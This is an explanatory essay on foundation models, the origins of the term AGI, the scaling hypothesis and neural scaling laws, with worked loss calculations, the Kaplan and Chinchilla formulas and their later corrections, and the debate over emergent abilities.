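# Foundation models, scaling trends and the renewed discussion of AGI

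## What are foundation models, and why did they bring AGI back into discussion?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that developers train once on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini; others handle images, sound, video or robot movements. These models have gained abilities quickly since about 2020, and much of the gain came from making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power.

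Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. For decades, most AI researchers regarded it as a remote or slightly embarrassing goal. Foundation models changed that because a single model could do many different things, which is roughly what "general" means, and because progress followed trends that people could measure and extrapolate.

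### How a foundation model works

A foundation model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a simple transformation to the sum and passes on the output. For example, if a unit receives 0.5 and 2 and its weights are 3 and −1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A common transformation replaces negative sums with zero, in which case the unit outputs 0. The weights are the network's parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and its 2020 successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

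A language model works on text that software has split into tokens. A token is a word or part of one, so "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of tokens, while a partly trained one might give "Paris" a probability of 1/4. The training program scores the prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits and a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, so lower is better. The program then calculates a small change to each parameter that would reduce the loss, makes the changes, and repeats the procedure over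 an enormous quantity of text.

In self-supervised training, nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is already in it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of BERT, a Google model that learned by filling gaps such as the one in "I like ___ sprouts". Researchers had long trained models on one task and reused them for another, but mostly with human-labelled data, and the cost of labelling kept the datasets small.

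This broad first stage is called pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples of the task they care about. To build a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, for example, they might fine-tune a pretrained model on a few thousand labelled reviews. The model does not have to learn English from those reviews, because it has already done so in pretraining.

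Most foundation models use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, a transformer computes how much weight to give to other tokens in the passage. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", for example, it can give "trophy" a large weight when processing the word "it". A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, which suits the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use for training. This made much larger models practical.

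### From one system per task to one model for many

Before foundation models, a translation program, a spam filter and an object recogniser were separate systems, each with its own data and often its own specialists. Bommasani and colleagues describe how such systems gradually came to have more in common. From the 1990s, many applications used the same learning algorithms, but for hard problems in language and vision, experts still wrote code by hand to turn raw sentences or images into features the algorithm could use. Deep learning, the revival of large neural networks around 2010, removed much of that work because a network could find useful features in raw pixels. The same network design also served many purposes. Developers still commonly trained a new network for each task, until foundation models allowed them to share the trained model itself.

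"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" places the turning point for these models around 2019. Until then, self-supervised language models were one specialty within language research. Soon afterwards, nearly every leading language system was adapted from one of a few models, such as BERT. Improving a shared model now benefits every system built on it, but any flaw spreads just as widely. Some abilities also appeared without anyone designing them, such as GPT-3's ability to take on a new task from a written description alone.

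Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers centred on Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model". They found "language model" too narrow, and thought "pretrained model" described the technique but not the change in how people build and use AI. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it obscured that the model is unfinished and needs adaptation before use. By "foundation" they meant something incomplete that supports what others build on it, though they could not yet tell whether this one was trustworthy. The term therefore makes no claim about general intelligence, and that claim has a separate history.

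### Where the term "AGI" came from

The founders of AI research expected human-level machines within a generation. Herbert Simon, one of those founders, wrote in 1965 that they would take twenty years. Funders lost patience in the 1970s, and again after a second wave of optimism in the 1980s. By the 1990s, most researchers kept to narrow problems where they could show results.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. It appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, on the danger that new technologies would set off an arms race. Gubrud used the term for machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He did not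 require them to be conscious, only able to replace people in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

The term "AGI" arose again, independently, around 2002. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI", which they knew would annoy everyone else in the field. Goertzel asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative, "strong AI", seemed to insult existing systems as weak. It also already had another meaning in philosophy, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007. He also had reservations about the word "general", since any real system will be better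 at some problems than at others.

Few people adopted the term AGI at this stage, and their subject was disreputable. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s, if you even talked about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalled organising a first workshop in 2006, where he discovered that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, which they hid to protect their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and its organisers deliberately favoured no method. In 2013 Goertzel conceded that the field had not yet had a dramatic success. Its researchers shared a goal, but they had no agreed technique for reaching it and no trend from which to estimate when they might.

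Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. TIME reported in 2023 that he had believed for more than two decades that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Most researchers dismissed the forecast, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent figures in deep learning. In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, both changed their minds and predicted human-level AI in five to twenty years.

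As the term AGI spread, its meaning loosened. By September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, many people used the term to mean intelligence far above the human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser also interviewed, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow area, and he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate. On this view, foundation models were general early on, and the open question was how capable they would become. Two short texts, from 2019 and 2020, gave the reason for expecting them to become much more capable.

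### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he saw repeatedly in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps in the short run and is satisfying to them. Then progress levels off, and eventually a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if the computing power available to them will stay the same.

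Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, except that the program also learned by playing against itself. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later moved further in that direction. Computer vision replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and that researchers should build in only the means of discovering structure in the world, not their own ideas of what that structure is.

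Sutton chose these cases himself, and they have fairly clear measures of success, such as a won game or a correct transcript. They support the claim that general methods overtake hand-built ones as computation gets cheaper, but they do not show that any particular method will reach human level, or how much computation that would take. Some built-in structure also remained, since the vision networks of the time, as Sutton acknowledged, still relied on convolution, a design that applies the same small filter across an image.

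A year later the independent writer Gwern Branwen extended this lesson into a prediction in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, prompted by GPT-3. GPT-3 was similar in design to GPT-2 but more than a hundred times larger, and its loss fell roughly in line with earlier trends, although many people had expected the extra size to bring little improvement. The strong form of the hypothesis, as Gwern described it, holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on large and varied data. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers must invent separate algorithms, roughly one for each function of a mammal's brain, before enlarging them.

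Gwern argues that predicting text can produce something like intelligence partly because a network can't memorise everything it has to predict. A network can store thousands of worked additions in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so memorising works better at first. But the internet contains far more sums than a network can store, and past some point the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn the general procedure.

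The rest of the answer lies in what a model must learn to lower its loss, measured here in bits per character of English text. Random guessing among the 256 possible values of a byte gives a loss of 8 bits. Knowing how often each letter and space occurs lowers this to about 5, and knowing which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits. People achieve about 0.7. The later gains are tiny and hard to get. For example, a model that always chooses the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern inferred that eliminating the last fractions of a bit requires most of what people mean by understanding, because a model can do it only by getting causes, intentions and long arguments right.

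The same arithmetic also supports a more sceptical reading. If reasoning lowers the loss so little, training rewards it only weakly, and a small improvement in loss may come from reasoning or from memorising a few more facts. Gwern had long found the thesis logically sound but unconvincing, until GPT-3 supplied evidence, and acknowledged knowing of nobody who could say which abilities a further 30% fall in loss would bring. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* found that the scaling trends still held.

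### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas make an argument from scaling to AGI:

1. A model's loss falls predictably as its developers increase its size, its training data and its computing power.
2. Lower loss brings broader abilities.
3. The same approach works across language, vision and robotics.
4. The inputs, including chips, electricity, data and money, can keep growing.

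Conclusion: AI with human-level general ability may therefore come soon.

Any one of the premises could fail while the others hold. Loss could keep falling as predicted while models only learned more facts, which Gwern listed as one reason for doubt. Or each fall in loss could bring new abilities until loss stopped falling. Models could also match people at every task done through a keyboard but be unable to do physical work such as cooking. In that case, the conclusion could still hold if AGI is defined by cognitive tasks, but it would be harder to defend under Gubrud's definition, which covers "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

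The growth of inputs could end for reasons unrelated to AI research. In 2022 Gwern pointed to a possible collapse in investment and, more seriously, a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A war there could destroy the factories that make advanced chips and set back production for years. Training might also require more text than exists.

The premises are logically independent but related in practice. Investors pay for larger models because earlier ones proved useful, so the growth of inputs (premise 4) depends partly on whether lower loss keeps bringing new abilities (premise 2). This affects how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the four were statistically independent, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the truth of one premise makes another more likely, that chance is higher.

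Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that models are moving towards AGI, not when they will reach it. Whether that happens soon depends on how fast the inputs grow and how much further the loss has to fall before a model matches people, and neither number follows from the premises. AGI could still be possible if one of the premises is false. If DeepMind's weaker version of the hypothesis was right, researchers could still reach AGI by inventing the missing algorithms, though the trends in size, data and computing power would then be of little use in predicting when.

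## How does performance depend on model size, data and computing power?

Experiments support the first premise of the argument from scaling, that loss falls predictably with model size, data and computing power. Researchers trained hundreds of language models of different sizes, recorded the loss of each, and fitted simple formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results. Developers rely on these formulas to plan a large training run because they can usually afford to do it only once.

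### Calculating the loss

Almost all of this work uses cross-entropy loss, the loss defined earlier, averaged over all the tokens of a text. Scaling research normally uses natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones, so the loss is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a text begins "The chemist Marie" and continues with four more tokens, to which a model gave these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
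|---|---|---|
| Curie | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| discovered | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| polonium | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 6.91, so the average is 1.73 nats per token. A model that chose evenly among e^1.73, or about 5.6, tokens at every step would have the same loss. Researchers call the 5.6 figure the perplexity.

The one surprising token, "polonium", supplies two thirds of the total. Real models show a similar imbalance. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the loss of a family of language models on about 10 million tokens. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but a minority of tokens, with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, contributed most of the average.

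### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C, as long as the other factors were not holding the model back:

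- L is proportional to N^−0.076
- L is proportional to D^−0.095
- L is proportional to C^−0.050

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5% whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%, and ten times more compute lowers it by about 11%. The trends held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little more than two in data.

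Because these exponents are small, large increases in scale reduce the loss only slightly. Taken literally, the laws imply that halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much compute.

Other design choices mattered much less. A network of 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and roughly the same number of parameters. An older design, the LSTM, matched the transformer on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was slightly higher than on web text, but it fell with size at nearly the same rate. They saw no sign of the trends levelling off, but noted that the trends must do so eventually because language is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero.

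### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that includes such a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from having limited data.

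Training compute, C, depends on both the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. For each token, a transformer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with a detailed count for six model sizes and found it accurate to within about 10%.

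The formula can be used to compare two DeepMind models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Compute (operations) | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

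Gopher's size penalty is smaller than Chinchilla's, but its data penalty is much larger. Chinchilla therefore has a lower predicted loss at similar training compute, and it needs much less compute to run because it has a quarter of the parameters.

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test this prediction. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the exam result, because Chinchilla's larger training text was more likely to include some of the test passages. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and because these were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

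### Dividing compute between size and data

The two teams gave conflicting advice on how to use additional compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so most extra compute should go into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only about 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team found an exponent close to 0.5, so the developer would increase model size and tokens about 3.2 times each.

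Developers at first followed the earlier advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the usual rule of thumb.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the main cause of the disagreement was the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for all its models, so the rate barely fell in short runs.

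Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one feature of the method at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Change to the method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
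| Count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model, with no decay | 0.50 |

The decay that Hoffmann's team suspected made little difference, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without it. The other corrections, which all concern small models, mattered more. For example, Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best run would have been at small budgets. Small models therefore needed more tokens than they should have just to get through the warm-up, which made the ideal amount of data seem to grow very slowly with compute.

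Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, emphasise instead that Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. In a large model these are a negligible share of the total, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters they make up half. Pearce and Song started from Hoffmann's formula, removed the embedding parameters and restricted the model sizes to Kaplan's range. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

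A good fit is weak evidence that a trend will continue far beyond the data. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's set-up, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained more than 99% of the variation in the best model size. The exponent was still wrong, and developers who followed it trained models that were too large for their data.

### What the re-fit corrected

Hoffmann's team estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, compared models of different sizes at the same compute, and fitted the formula. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the fitted formula implied about 70.

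Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a chart in the paper, reading size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Fitting the same formula to these points gave

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

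The published constants were off for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the program that searched for the best constants stop too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the results look far too precise. Besiroglu's team calculated that error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

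With the new constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but the gap is about half what it was with the published constants. The higher floor matters more for the argument from scaling, because it leaves less room for improvement. Chinchilla was 0.25 nats above the floor with the published constants and is 0.16 above it with the new ones. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the amount of loss that further scaling could remove is quite uncertain.

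### What ten times more compute buys

The re-fitted formula shows what happens if a developer starts from Chinchilla and repeatedly increases compute tenfold, dividing the increase equally between size and data:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
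| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor. The third increase therefore requires a hundred times as much additional compute as the first and reduces the loss by less than half as much. Halving the remaining loss takes about 50 times the compute from any starting point. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest models used in the fit had only about 16 billion parameters.

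The table also assumes that the supply of text grows with the model. If the developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty would stay at 0.075, and even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.89. A hundredfold increase in compute achieves roughly the same loss when data and model size grow together.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it will be cheaper to run. They accept a higher loss than the same training budget could achieve. Under the re-fitted formula, a model with half as many parameters as Chinchilla would match its loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but each answer would cost about half as much.

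### Why do power laws appear?

None of these formulas explains why loss should follow a power law. There are several theories, each of which works on simplified data but less well on language.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a scaling law from the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent ways the data can vary. Photographs of one face may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle and the lighting change, d is small. On this theory, a network divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and fits a flat piece to each, as one might approximate a curve with short straight lines. Halving the width of the regions shrinks the gap between curve and line to a quarter, and the squared error to a sixteenth. But halving the width in all d directions takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about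 2^d times as many parameters. The loss is then proportional to N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. This is a power law whose exponent depends only on the data.

The theory worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks with a chosen number of inputs, and it roughly fitted small image classifiers. For language models, the measured exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension d of about 53, but they measured at least 90. They argue that 4/d is only a minimum for the exponent, which makes the result consistent with the theory but also means the theory did not predict it.

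Michaud and colleagues propose instead that models learn separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, starting with those most often needed to predict the training text. They assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common skills and many rare ones. A larger model can learn more skills, but each new one is rarer than the last and so lowers the average loss by less. Adding up the frequencies of the skills not yet learned gives a power law for the loss.

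In a test of this idea, a network was trained on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. It learned each puzzle quite suddenly once it had enough parameters or data, but its average loss fell smoothly, as a power law. If language models work in the same way, a smooth loss curve could hide the fact that particular abilities appear suddenly.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than in a single jump, so several skills would have to contribute to each prediction. Michaud's team found only tentative signs that the frequencies of skills follow the power law the theory requires. The simplest version of the theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured a larger one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival model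 that also assumes separate skills, but the network learns them one after another. Its exponents for training time look closer to published ones.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides the most precise test on real text. Its theory concerns how far back in a passage a model can find useful clues. The statistical link between two words weakens as the distance between them grows, and in a small dataset the distant links are indistinguishable from chance. More data makes more distant links detectable, so the model can use a longer stretch of text to predict the next token.

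How much this helps depends on β, which measures how quickly the links weaken with distance (unrelated to the β in Hoffmann's formula), and γ, which measures how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model is given more of the preceding text. The predicted exponent for data is γ/(2β). This gave 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185, for a collection of simple children's stories and about 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of models that the team then trained, without the theory being adjusted to fit them. But in these experiments the useful stretch of text was only a few tens of tokens long. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can handle passages of more than 100,000, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that scale.

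Both the skills theory and Cagnetta's assume that the loss follows a power law because something in the data already does. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar argument, starting from the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare. But the experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) produced power laws in the loss even with data that had no power-law pattern, such as random walks through a network of points. Power laws in language may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for scaling laws. No theory can yet predict the scale at which the trends for the largest models will end.

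### How far the laws can be relied on

Without an established theory to support the laws, confidence in them depends on whether they predict new results. They have done this well for loss. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) fitted a law to small models and used it to predict the loss of runs that took 300 times more compute. The predictions were accurate, even for a model trained on about 640 tokens per parameter, far above the usual ratio.

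Longer extrapolations depend on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas. On one collection of training runs, the new formula and Hoffmann's both explained more than 99% of the variation in loss, but the new formula's error was about a third of Hoffmann's in predictions for models larger than those in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their trend at high compute, which suggests that the best models at very large compute budgets may be smaller than their law implies.

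A scaling law also holds only for the training setup it was fitted to. Changing the training texts, or how they are split into tokens, changes the law's constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. Careful data selection can make loss fall faster than a power law, according to earlier work cited by Cagnetta and colleagues. A scaling law therefore can't predict how much developers will gain from improving their methods, and progress can be faster than the law implies.

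The formula also does not cover repeated data. Hoffmann's team fitted it to models trained on almost all of their text only once. They estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens of new text to make the best use of its compute. A developer who cannot find that much has to reuse text, which the formula counts as if it were new.

Scaling laws predict loss, but most users care about how well a model performs tasks. Gadre and colleagues found that they could predict a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a law fitted to models trained with much less compute. Results on individual tasks were much harder to predict. The relationship between loss and error also depended on the training data. Models trained on a web dataset called C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text, but they did no better on the tasks than models trained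 on other datasets.

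## Does better prediction bring broader abilities?

Models with lower loss usually perform better on a wide range of tasks, which supports the second premise of the argument from scaling. But the link between loss and task performance is looser than the one between loss and compute, and a high score does not always mean the model has the ability the test is named after.

### What GPT-3 could do from a few examples

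The first strong evidence came from GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and tested them on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning. In the few-shot setting, they gave the model a prompt containing some solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. The model continued the text with its parameters unchanged, so only the prompt indicated what the task was.

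| Parameters | Trivia questions | Two-digit addition | Removing stray symbols from a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| 6.7 billion | 52% | 12% | 11% |
| 13 billion | 58% | 56% | 27% |
| 175 billion | 71% | 100% | 67% |

Trivia scores rose steadily with model size, but scores on addition stayed low up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rose abruptly. On three-digit addition, almost all the improvement came between the two largest models, from 8% to 80%.

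The largest model did more than repeat sums from its training text. Brown and colleagues searched that text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The search covered just two ways of writing a sum, but the model often failed to carry a one, which also suggests it was working out answers rather than recalling them. It also answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, on which applicants had averaged 57%. But it could almost never spell a word backwards, and it did little better than chance on a hard test of whether one statement follows from another.

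Brown and colleagues did not settle how much a model learns a new task from the prompt and how much it recognises one from its training. The word puzzles suggest some real learning, because they are artificial enough to be rare on the web and the model could solve hardly any of them without examples in the prompt.

### Why predicting text might require ability

Text on the internet is largely a record of people thinking. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a model that gets better at predicting this text also gets better at modelling the results of political argument, mathematical reasoning and historical recall. Many tasks can also be written as a question followed by its answer, and predicting the words of the answer is then the same as doing the task.

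Better prediction is a good reason to expect broader abilities, but it does not prove they will follow. A lower loss on exam answers means the model has become more likely to give those answers, but scaling laws predict only the average loss over all kinds of text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give two reasons why the loss on exam answers can differ from the average. Some documents have much higher losses than others, and a question unlike anything in the training text tests how well the model generalises, which depends on more than its training loss.

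A model can also gain an ability with little change in its average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives these answers rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005 nats. The first tenfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by about a hundred times as much, according to the re-fitted Chinchilla formula. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the loss curve alone which abilities a model has gained, and have to test for them.

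### Abilities that were absent in smaller models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's addition. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As compute increases, scores stay near chance until some threshold and then rise. GPT-3 models scored above chance on the MMLU exam questions only at 175 billion parameters. Some techniques also had thresholds. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion or fewer.

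A model's failure at a given scale can be misleading. For example, in the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be its design, because it reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM had the same basic design but was trained with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

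If abilities arrive this way, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from small models. Current failures are then weaker evidence that scaling will stop working, but it is also harder to say what the next increase in scale will bring. Wei and colleagues did not regard the thresholds as fixed, since better training data can lower them. LLaMA-13B, a later model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

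### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^n. For an answer of ten tokens:

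| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy on each token from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes the score, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 takes the score from 35% to 90%. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model in the first row would have about a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which would make it seem to lack the ability altogether.

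Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models got some right. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed jumps in performance. Over 92% of these jumps appeared under two measures, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first.

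Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability. In small image networks, the error in reconstructed pictures fell steadily as the networks got larger. When the researchers counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct pictures.

### Which jumps remain

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models that scored near chance. But they had also seen jumps in multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get every token of a long answer right. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps came from the choice of measure, not that real jumps are impossible.

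The best evidence for real thresholds comes from Du and colleagues, who compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of size or length of training. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models scored no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve.

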